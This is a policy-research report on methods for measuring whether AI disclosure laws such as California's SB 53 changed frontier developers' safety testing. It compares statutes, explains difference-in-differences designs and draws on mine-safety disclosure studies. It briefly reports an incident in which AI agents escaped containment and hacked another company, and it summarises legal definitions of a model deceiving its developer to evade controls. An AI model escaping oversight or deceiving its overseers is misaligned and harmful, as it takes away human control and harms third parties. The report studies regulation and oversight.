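# Research designs for detecting whether AI disclosure laws changed developers' safety methods

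## The laws, the developers they cover and what counts as a change

An AI disclosure law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to publish or report how they manage severe risks, but does not require particular safety methods. California passed the first one in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed very similar laws, and the European Union applies stricter rules to largely the same companies.

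The thinking behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the governor. The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Developers hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them choose their safety methods but requires them to describe those methods publicly. The hope is that companies that must disclose their safety testing will do more of it or do it better, or at least won't do less.

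It is hard to find out whether that happens. A disclosure law changes developers' documents almost by definition, but outsiders see little of what goes on in the laboratory. The laws bind only a handful of companies. Those companies knew for months that the rules were coming and influenced their wording, so a simple comparison of 2025 with 2026 will mislead. Before choosing a better comparison, a researcher needs to know exactly which duties apply to which developer and what would count as a change.

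### SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It is not entirely certain which companies exceed these thresholds. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, concerns only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical,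 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime carried out by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A developer below the revenue line only has to include its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, none of which concerns catastrophic risk.

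Every frontier developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers in both tiers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against employees who work on such risks when they report a danger or a violation.

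The rest falls on large frontier developers alone, and it is most of what makes the law interesting. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations once it has made those assessments
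- reviewing both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- responding to critical safety incidents
- governing all this internally
- managing the risk from its own internal use of its models

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Its transparency reports must also summarize the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under the framework. It must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule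 it chooses. It must also run an internal channel for staff to report dangers anonymously.

Secondary accounts sometimes misstate which duties apply to which tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise careful explainer, lists the risk summaries among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only of large ones. A researcher who relied on the explainer to group companies would misclassify some of them. Only large frontier developers face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the chapter sets no fine for doing so.

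SB 53 leaves developers very free to choose their safety methods. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, so on a literal reading, a company that hardly used outside evaluators could satisfy the item on third parties by saying so. SB 1047, the predecessor that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required shutdown capabilities and annual independent audits. Still, SB 53 requires more than disclosure. The duty to "comply with" the framework lets the state enforce a company's own promises, and the statute directly requires an anonymous reporting channel.

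### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version differed considerably from SB 53, but the amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Much of the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53 clause for clause. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The dates and duties for Illinois below come from the National Law Review. The EU column combines the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that a company can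 sign and follow to show that it complies with the AI Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same | Presumption of systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | More than $500 million with affiliates | Same | Same | None |
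| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements; 1 January 2028 for most else | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one; justification of material changes within 30 days | Same, but the framework must describe its subjects "in detail" | Large developers publish one; yearly review; material updates within 30 days | Signatories give a framework to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where needed |
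| Report on each model | Basic facts from all; risk summaries from large developers | Same | Similar | Signatories send the AI Office a detailed report before release |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm |
| Risk from internal use | Summary to the state, normally quarterly | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Not among the main duties that the National Law Review lists | No separate filing; the Code covers the model's whole lifecycle |
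| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, including ownership, renewed at least every two years | Annual disclosure statement | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual independent audit of compliance with the framework, from 2028 | Independent external evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

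The date for incident reporting in the Illinois column is uncertain. The National Law Review gives January 2028 as the start of reporting, while The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* states that the whole Illinois regime starts in 2027, with overlapping reporting duties from then on. Researchers will need to check the enrolled act before using the Illinois dates.

The two EU instruments prescribe safety practices as well as disclosure. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A company that openly reported doing none of this would breach Article 55, whereas the same report might arguably satisfy SB 53 as a thin but honest framework. The Code sets out how a signatory should carry out these duties. The company must test its model but still chooses much of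 its own test suite.

Illinois's law also goes beyond disclosure. It is the first in the US to require annual third-party compliance audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Developers must undergo these audits whatever they write in their frameworks. The auditors check whether practice matches the framework, and redacted summaries of their findings will be public from 2028.

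New York's additions are more modest. A large developer that already complies with SB 53 has little to do for the RAISE Act beyond registering, reporting incidents faster and perhaps writing at greater length. If its safety testing changes in the spring of 2027, it will be hard to tell which law caused the change. More states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks that includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

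### Preemption and enforcement up to December 2026

Federal law could still displace the state laws, but it has not done so yet. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the past year's attempts, none of which is a statute: Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws; a White House legislative framework in March; and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July.

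Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 for developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. In its original form, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Panels were still discussing the matter at the start of December. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a Utah legislator who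 objected to a three-year preemption clause in the federal proposal and planned to reintroduce his own bill with published safety protocols and incident reports.

Throughout 2026, developers had reason to doubt that SB 53 would last. A developer with that doubt might publish a document, which takes little effort, but not rebuild its testing programme, which takes much more. A weak effect on practice in the first year could therefore reflect doubts about the law's survival as much as any weakness in disclosure itself.

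California's Attorney General does not appear to have sued anyone under SB 53 yet, although there may be investigations that have not been announced. The most discussed test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

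The statutory definition makes this less surprising. It covers only four kinds of critical safety incident. The first three are unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test meant to elicit that behaviour and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures no one and causes well under a billion dollars in damage can fall outside all four.

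National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened a registration portal and that its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. In September California enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* does not mention an annual duty like the one in Illinois.

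### Three kinds of document

Most of the evidence on what developers do comes from documents that the developers write, and it helps to keep three of them apart.

A safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework", is a developer's standing document on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which existed well before SB 53. In the statute's findings, as they appear in AGORA's copy, the California legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. Its only criticism there was that not all of these developers were reporting consistently and sufficiently.

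Under SB 53, a developer can leave its voluntary safety document unchanged and write a separate compliance framework to satisfy the statute. Anthropic did so, publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to comply applies to the framework that the statute requires, so a promise that appears only in the voluntary document may carry less legal weight, although the ban on misleading statements about risk management still applies to both. A researcher who reads only one document could report that a commitment has disappeared when it has moved to the other, or that it has become binding when it has not.

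A system card is a report on a single model, usually published the day the model is released, that describes the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it applied. SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card. System cards were common before the law and typically contain far more than it requires, so a new item in a 2026 card is weak evidence that the law had an effect unless the item matches one of its requirements.

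### Disclosure, commitment and practice

A law can change a developer's disclosures (what it reveals), commitments (what it promises) or practices (what it does). Safety methods are practices, so this report is about changes in practice.

Biological-weapons uplift, for example, is the extra ability a model gives someone trying to make a biological weapon, beyond what they could manage with a search engine and textbooks. A developer can measure it with a controlled trial. The developer recruits people without specialist training, gives half of them the model and half only the internet, sets both groups tasks that stand in for steps towards producing a pathogen, and compares the scores. Cheaper methods include asking the model written questions about laboratory problems or having biologists probe it for a few days.

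Suppose a large frontier developer runs uplift trials. The commitment is the statement in its safety framework that it will run a trial before releasing any model much more capable than the last, and will add safeguards if the group with the model does better by a stated margin. The disclosure is the report in the new model's system card that a trial took place, that the result was below the margin, and that an outside firm helped with the design. The practice is the trial itself. The developer ran it a month before launch, with forty participants over two weeks, on a version of the model from which it had removed the trained refusals, and gave the results to the person who decided whether to release the model.

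The company's framework, its disclosures and its testing can each change without the others. Suppose the company had run such trials since 2024 without disclosing them. Once SB 53 obliges it to summarise them, it discloses more but tests no more people than before. Or suppose it cuts the trial from forty people to eight. The card may still truthfully report that a trial took place with a result below the margin, and the framework needs no edit if it never specified the number of participants.

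The law can even weaken developers' written commitments. SB 53 penalizes a company for breaching a framework that the company writes itself, so its lawyers have an obvious reason to replace "we will run a controlled trial" with "we assess uplift using methods that may include controlled trials". The company's biologists may still work as they did before. A researcher who compared only the two texts would record a decline in safety, while one who counted pages in the system card might record an improvement.

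### The effect of a law

The effect of SB 53 on a developer's practice is the gap between what the developer did and what the same developer would have done had the law not existed. The second quantity is the counterfactual. In symbols, let *Y* be some measure of practice for one developer in 2026, say the number of participants in its uplift trials that year. Write *Y*(1) for its value with the law and *Y*(0) for its value without. Then

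effect = *Y*(1) − *Y*(0).

For a developer that the law binds, nobody will ever observe *Y*(0). What people usually look at instead is the change since the year before, and that change mixes two things:

*Y*(1) − *Y*₂₀₂₅ = [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] + [*Y*(0) − *Y*₂₀₂₅].

The first bracket is the effect. The second is drift, the change that would have happened without the law because models grew more capable, competitors moved faster, a new head of safety arrived or money ran short. A before-and-after comparison measures the effect correctly only if drift is zero, which is unlikely in this industry. Some invented figures show how large the error can be.

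| What happened | Participants in 2025 | 2026, with the law | 2026, without it | Visible change | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law prompts a new trial | 0 | 40 | 0 | +40 | +40 |
| The trial was coming anyway | 0 | 40 | 40 | +40 | 0 |
| The developer carries on as it would have | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The law saves a trial from cancellation | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | +40 |
| Compliance work takes staff away from testing | 40 | 20 | 40 | −20 | −20 |

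The third and fourth rows look the same from outside. In the third, the law codifies a practice that the developer already had and would have kept. In the fourth, the company was going to drop the trial because it was slow and expensive, and the law kept it from doing so. Nothing visible changes in 2026, but the law's effect on that developer is as large as in the first row.

SB 53 has a mechanism that could produce the case in the fourth row. Once a practice is in a company's published framework, dropping it is awkward because the company must either break its own framework and risk a fine, or change the text and publish a justification within 30 days. A practice that the framework never mentioned can lapse without anyone outside noticing. So if the law preserves practices, it should preserve the ones that developers wrote down in specific terms and do little for the rest. Researchers could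 test this prediction, though developers' incentive to write vaguely makes that harder.

The legislature's remark that major developers already published frameworks also suggests that SB 53 probably did little to make those companies create them. Any effects are more likely to appear in what the frameworks and cards contain, in the survival of practices that would otherwise have lapsed, and among developers who were slower to publish.

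"Had the law not existed" differs from "had the law not yet taken effect". A developer that changed its testing in October 2025 because SB 53 had just passed was responding to the law, even though the law imposed no duties on it until January 2026. A researcher who uses late 2025 as the baseline would therefore include part of the law's effect in that baseline.

Researchers also have to decide which other laws stay in place in the counterfactual. The EU's duties to evaluate and mitigate began five months before SB 53 took effect, and they apply to most large developers that sell in Europe. To measure what SB 53 added, researchers have to keep the EU rules in the counterfactual, and the effect may be close to zero for a company that already runs its tests to the Code of Practice. The New York and Illinois laws are different because SB 53 helped bring them about. Researchers can count what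 those laws do as part of SB 53's total effect, or hold them fixed and estimate its direct effect. Both approaches are defensible, but their estimates will differ.

Finally, a law that changes developers' practice does not necessarily improve safety. Using forty participants rather than none is a change in method, but the designs in this report cannot show whether it made a biological attack less likely.

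### What outsiders can see

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) is the fullest treatment so far of how California should run its law. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published the report on 10 November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead author and Ziosi and eleven others as co-authors. It describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check the companies' claims. One author has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers to OpenAI.

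Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that there is no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the statute favors the group's view, because SB 53 gives the state reports to read and a right to sue but no routine inspection. Ziosi and colleagues come close to this view. They want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make.

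For a researcher, the practical upshot depends on the practice. The statute sorts them roughly as follows.

| Practice | What anyone can read | What the state also receives | What normally stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for catastrophic risk before release | Summaries of the assessments and their results | Nothing further as a routine | Raw results, test conditions, tests that it ran and left out |
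| Work with outside evaluators | The extent of their involvement | Nothing further as a routine | Their access, their time, their disagreements with the developer |
| The decision to release a model | The review process in the framework; the release date | Nothing further as a routine | Who decided, on what evidence, and whether a bad result could have stopped it |
| Security of model weights | A description, possibly with redactions | Nothing further as a routine | The actual controls; thefts that injure nobody |
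| Internal use of unreleased models | The approach in the framework | Periodic confidential summaries | The full assessments and the scale of use |
| Safety incidents | Anonymous totals, yearly from 2027 | Individual reports of incidents above the threshold | Everything below the threshold |
| Warnings from staff | Anonymous totals, yearly from 2027 | Reports that staff make to the Attorney General | Reports through the internal channel |

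The material in the middle column is deliberately withheld from researchers. California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employee reports from its Public Records Act, and New York exempts the first two from its disclosure law. Developers may also redact material in the public column where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years, so a court or a later inquiry could request it.

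The released model gives outsiders one source of evidence that does not depend on the documents. Anyone with access can ask successive models about pathogens and record which questions each model refuses to answer. This measures a safeguard directly, but it does not show whether the developer ran an uplift trial before choosing the safeguard, or how seriously the developer took the result.

Evidence about developers' practices should improve somewhat. New York's financial regulator, which houses the office that runs the RAISE Act, wants internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help that office review companies' frameworks, The Paypers reports. Neither step makes the filings public. The Illinois audit summaries will be public, with redactions, and from 2028 they should provide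 the first regular third-party evidence under a US law about whether developers follow their frameworks. Because they will come two years after SB 53 took effect, they will be too late to record what the same companies were doing before it.

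## Comparing covered and uncovered developers over time

SB 53's heavier duties bind only large frontier developers, so companies outside that group may give some idea of what would have happened without the law. A researcher can record the same practices at covered and uncovered developers, before and after the law, and subtract the change among the uncovered from the change among the covered. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If *C* is the average score of the covered developers and *U* that of the uncovered ones, then

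estimate = (*C*₂₀₂₆ − *C*₂₀₂₅) − (*U*₂₀₂₆ − *U*₂₀₂₅).

Subtracting each group's earlier result from its later one removes permanent differences between developers, such as Google having more staff than a start-up in both years. Subtracting one group's change from the other's then removes changes that affected everybody, such as the release of a new testing tool.

Suppose a researcher scores each developer by how many of 20 safety practices it follows. After the law takes effect, the covered developers' average rises from 11 to 15, and the uncovered developers' average rises from 6 to 8. Because the uncovered developers gained 2 points without being bound by the law, the researcher assumes the covered developers would also have gained 2 points without it, and estimates the law's effect as (15 − 11) − (8 − 6) = 2 points. A before-and-after comparison of the covered developers alone would give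 an estimate of 4 points.

The comparison assumes that the covered developers would also have gained 2 points without SB 53. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and it can hold even though the covered developers started 5 points higher. Nobody can check it directly, so researchers usually look at earlier years instead. If the two groups changed by similar amounts each year from 2022 to 2025, it is easier to believe that they would have kept doing so without the law. Their trends could still have diverged in 2026 for some other reason, for example because the largest developers' models became dangerous at hacking that year and the smaller developers' models did not.

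The method also assumes that the law left the uncovered developers alone. Suppose one of their 2 points came from the law after all, because they copied a testing protocol that a covered developer had published in order to comply. Drift was then only 1 point, and the true effect on the covered developers was 4 − 1 = 3. Economists call this kind of leak a spillover. Both assumptions appear in one equation:

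estimate = effect on covered − effect on uncovered + (drift of covered − drift of uncovered).

In the example, that is 3 − 1 + (1 − 1) = 2. A spillover can also push the estimate up. If covered developers hire safety researchers away from smaller rivals to comply with the law, the rivals' scores fall and the covered group looks better by comparison than it should. The "before" reading also has to predate the developers' first responses to the law.

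### Mine safety, where the method worked

Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010, requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include in their financial reports the serious safety citations, proposed fines and deaths at any American mines they own. American registrants must also announce within four business days any "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues to clear miners out of a hazardous area. Neither requirement applies to mine owners that are not registered with the SEC, which are mostly private companies.

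Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used the mines of unregistered owners as their comparison group. The journal version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), describes the same effects. Their sample for citations covered 2,726 mines with registered owners and 23,533 without, from 2002 to 2013. With so many mines and years, they estimated the effect by regression:

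*Y* = *β* × disclosed + mine effect + year effect + error.

*Y* is a mine's rate of citations or injuries in a given period, and "disclosed" is 1 once the mine's record appears in a financial report and 0 otherwise. The mine effect accounts for a mine's permanent dangers, and the year effect accounts for changes common to all mines. *β* is the difference-in-differences estimate.

Citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others. Injuries that killed a miner, disabled one permanently or kept one off work for at least a week fell by 13% per hour worked. Coal output per hour fell too, by 7.1%, which the team converted into extra labour costs of about 0.9% of revenue. (The working paper's abstract and Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* give 0.9% as the fall in productivity itself, which doesn't match the body of the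 paper.)

The federal mine inspectorate had published the same safety records on its website since 2000, so the researchers had a measure of safety for every mine in every year that did not depend on whether the owner had to disclose anything. They also knew that any effect of the law came from displaying the records more prominently, because the records were already public. A study of SB 53 would have neither advantage. The transparency report is both what the law requires and the researcher's main source on what the developer did, so a covered developer that merely writes more will seem to have improved.

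Christensen and colleagues also tested rival explanations. The two groups of mines had followed similar trends before 2010. But Congress acted after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people that April, and public anger might have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. The team therefore examined 2006, when another series of disasters led to a safety law that applied to all mines, and found that registered and unregistered owners responded to that law similarly. Inspectors might also have gone easier on a mine once its citations would reach investors. If they had downgraded serious citations to minor ones, which owners don't have to report, minor citations should have risen, but they fell along with serious ones.

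A researcher could try something like the 2006 test on AI developers. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising among other things to develop safety frameworks. The signatories included large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) and smaller ones (Mistral, Cohere, Naver and Zhipu). If both groups had responded alike, parallel trends would look plausible, but early signs suggest they did not. All four large companies have published frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, still urges Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) to publish a full one.

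Two other differences between mining and AI may keep the mining result from carrying over. Dodd-Frank covered mines whose owners were registered with the SEC, and registration has little to do with how dangerous a mine is; the average injury rates of the two groups were 1.45 and 1.34 per 200,000 hours. SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and revenue, both of which probably affect how much safety testing they would do without the law. Pressure from investors also seems to explain part of the mining effect. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after a company announced an imminent danger order, and Christensen and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to private firms. An AI developer without publicly traded shares would face less of that pressure, if any.

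### Who could serve as the comparison group

No group of AI developers both resembles the covered developers and is unaffected by the law. Uncovered developers that are more similar to the covered ones are also more influenced by the law, while there is less reason to expect that less similar developers would have followed the same trend without it.

Smaller American developers share a labour market, a set of customers and a federal government with the covered ones. Some of them train frontier models but fall below the revenue threshold, so SB 53's lighter duties already apply to them. Others expect to cross a threshold soon and may prepare early. Many of the rest have less capable models, or build on other companies' models, and have little reason to run an expensive trial of whether their product helps someone make a pathogen. As frontier models become more capable, covered developers face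 new risks to test for that these companies may not face.

Mistral, a French developer, has to follow the EU's rules for general-purpose models, as most covered developers do, so comparing it with them could isolate the effect SB 53 had beyond that of the EU rules. But this works only if Mistral and the covered developers would have responded to the EU rules in the same way, and their safety practices were very different to begin with. Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for dangerous capabilities for years, while Mistral came last of nine companies in the 2026 index. A researcher would also have to check which of Mistral's models fall under the EU's rules on systemic risk, and when.

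The same check is necessary for Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, because large business customers are one of the likelier channels for spillover. A bank that buys from both OpenAI and Cohere may well send them the same safety questionnaire, and once OpenAI has written its answers to suit SB 53, Cohere will have to match them. Naver, the South Korean internet company, is further from California, but South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, three weeks after SB 53 did. Any change in Naver's practices that year could reflect either law.

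Chinese developers such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba probably have the least contact with SB 53, but they are also the hardest to compare because China regulates AI under its own rules and on its own timetable. Alibaba might also be covered by SB 53, because its revenue is far above $500 million and only its use of computing power could keep it out of the statute's top tier.

Practices also spread between companies through staff and industry bodies. An engineer who moves from a covered developer to a start-up brings the test procedures along. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Anyone can read the Forum's technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks.

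Researchers can look for signs that the law's effects spilled over to uncovered developers. When an uncovered developer adopts a practice, its documents may use the statute's vocabulary or cite a covered developer's framework. Customers may be willing to share the questionnaires they send to developers. Researchers could also group uncovered developers by their exposure to the law, such as how many of their large customers also buy from covered developers. If the more exposed developers improved faster than the less exposed ones after the law, but not before it, spillover is the likely explanation, and a simple comparison of covered and uncovered developers would underestimate the law's effect.

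### The White House commitments as a baseline

Nobody has kept a record of safety practices designed for comparing covered and uncovered developers. The closest thing to a pre-law baseline is a study of how well companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Sixteen companies signed these eight commitments in 2023 and 2024, which range from adversarial testing to watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on evidence up to 31 December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed SB 53.

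The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The lowest score inside the forum was 67%, for Amazon and Meta, and the highest outside it was 53%, for IBM.

Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data cannot yet be used to estimate SB 53's effect by difference-in-differences or to check for parallel trends. They also did not score companies that had not signed the White House commitments, so the study cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. But they released all 480 scores with a justification and sources for each, and another team could apply the same criteria to evidence from the end of 2025 and the end of 2026.

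That team should not use all 30 indicators, because those on protecting children, supporting education and fighting climate change have no counterpart in SB 53. Fourteen companies also got full marks for watermarks, many only because they make no audio or images. If a practice does not apply to a company, a comparison of large and small developers should exclude it from that company's score rather than count it as a success.

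The scores are also uncertain. Two researchers scored each item independently and disagreed on about a quarter of them before the whole team resolved the differences. One of the published scores looks like an error. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, while the tables give it full marks. That discrepancy accounts for the paper's two averages for this commitment, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. With only sixteen companies, a mistake about one of them can shift the average by as much as the effect a researcher hopes to find.

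The scores also measure disclosure more than practice. Wang and colleagues gave a point only where a company had published evidence, so a developer that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero.

### The AI Safety Index as a panel

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a ready-made panel dataset, with editions published in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Outside experts review the evidence on each company and give it a letter grade in each of six domains. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them. It stopped gathering evidence for the July 2026 edition on 3 June, five months after SB 53 took effect.

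The table compares the seven companies that appear in both the 2026 edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). SB 53 probably covers the first five.

| Developer | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Change | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 | C+ to C+ | C to B− |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 | C to C+ | C to C+ |
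| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 | C− to C+ | D+ to C |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 | D to D+ | D+ to C− |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 | F to D− | D+ to D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 | F to F | F to D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 | F to F | F to F |

The five covered developers gained 0.03 on average and the two Chinese developers gained 0.18, so the estimate is −0.15. Taken at face value, this means SB 53 made developers slightly worse. Without xAI, the estimate is zero. In risk assessment alone, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside evaluators, the covered developers gained 0.38 and the Chinese developers did not gain, for an estimate of +0.38. For safety frameworks, the estimate is almost exactly zero.

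I would not read any of these figures as an effect of the law.

 

The indicators changed between editions. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024), had 42 indicators, the July 2025 edition had 33, and the July 2026 edition has 37. Going by their titles, 31 carried over from 2025 to 2026. The institute dropped two security tests and added six items, including military use of AI and whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice. It also moved lobbying from the governance domain to information sharing. The indicator titles for risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety stayed essentially the same from July 2025 to July 2026, so a researcher should prefer those domains to the overall score.

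The graders also changed, with only four people sitting on both the July 2025 and July 2026 panels, and each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators within a domain. If a new panel is harsher on every company equally, the second subtraction removes the effect, but DeepSeek's score was already so close to zero that it could not fall much further. The institute keeps individual grades confidential. If it released those four reviewers' grades, even anonymously, researchers could remove much of the noise caused by the change in graders.

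SB 53 also changed the grading. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, to be used as a reference point but not as a rubric. Reviewers may have become stricter with companies bound by the laws, or given them credit for complying. The institute had earlier added a guide to Chinese regulation, which may have raised Chinese companies' grades. Z.ai's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D− although it had not published one, and the institute notes that this rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment.

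Some of xAI's fall may reflect less disclosure rather than worse practice. The institute sends each company a survey, and 2026 was the first year xAI did not return it. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The index includes some grades from before California's law. United Nations University gives the December 2024 grades as C for Anthropic, D+ for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and D− for xAI. All four companies' grades had risen by July 2025, before the law passed. The first edition graded only one company outside the probable covered group, Zhipu, so the comparison group's early trend is based on a single developer.

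### How much a handful of developers can prove

The usual formulas for statistical significance assume many independent units. Christensen and colleagues had 151 registered owners in their sample and calculated margins of error by owner rather than by mine, because mines with the same owner share management. A study of SB 53 may have only five covered developers. Scoring ten models or a hundred practices from each would still leave the study with five decision-makers.

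A permutation test suits small groups better. The researcher calculates how much each developer's score changed, then reassigns the "covered" labels among the developers in every possible way, recalculating the estimate each time. The one-sided p-value is the share of these assignments that give an estimate at least as high as the actual assignment does. Because the actual assignment is always included, the p-value can't be smaller than one divided by the number of assignments.

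| Developers in total | Covered | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
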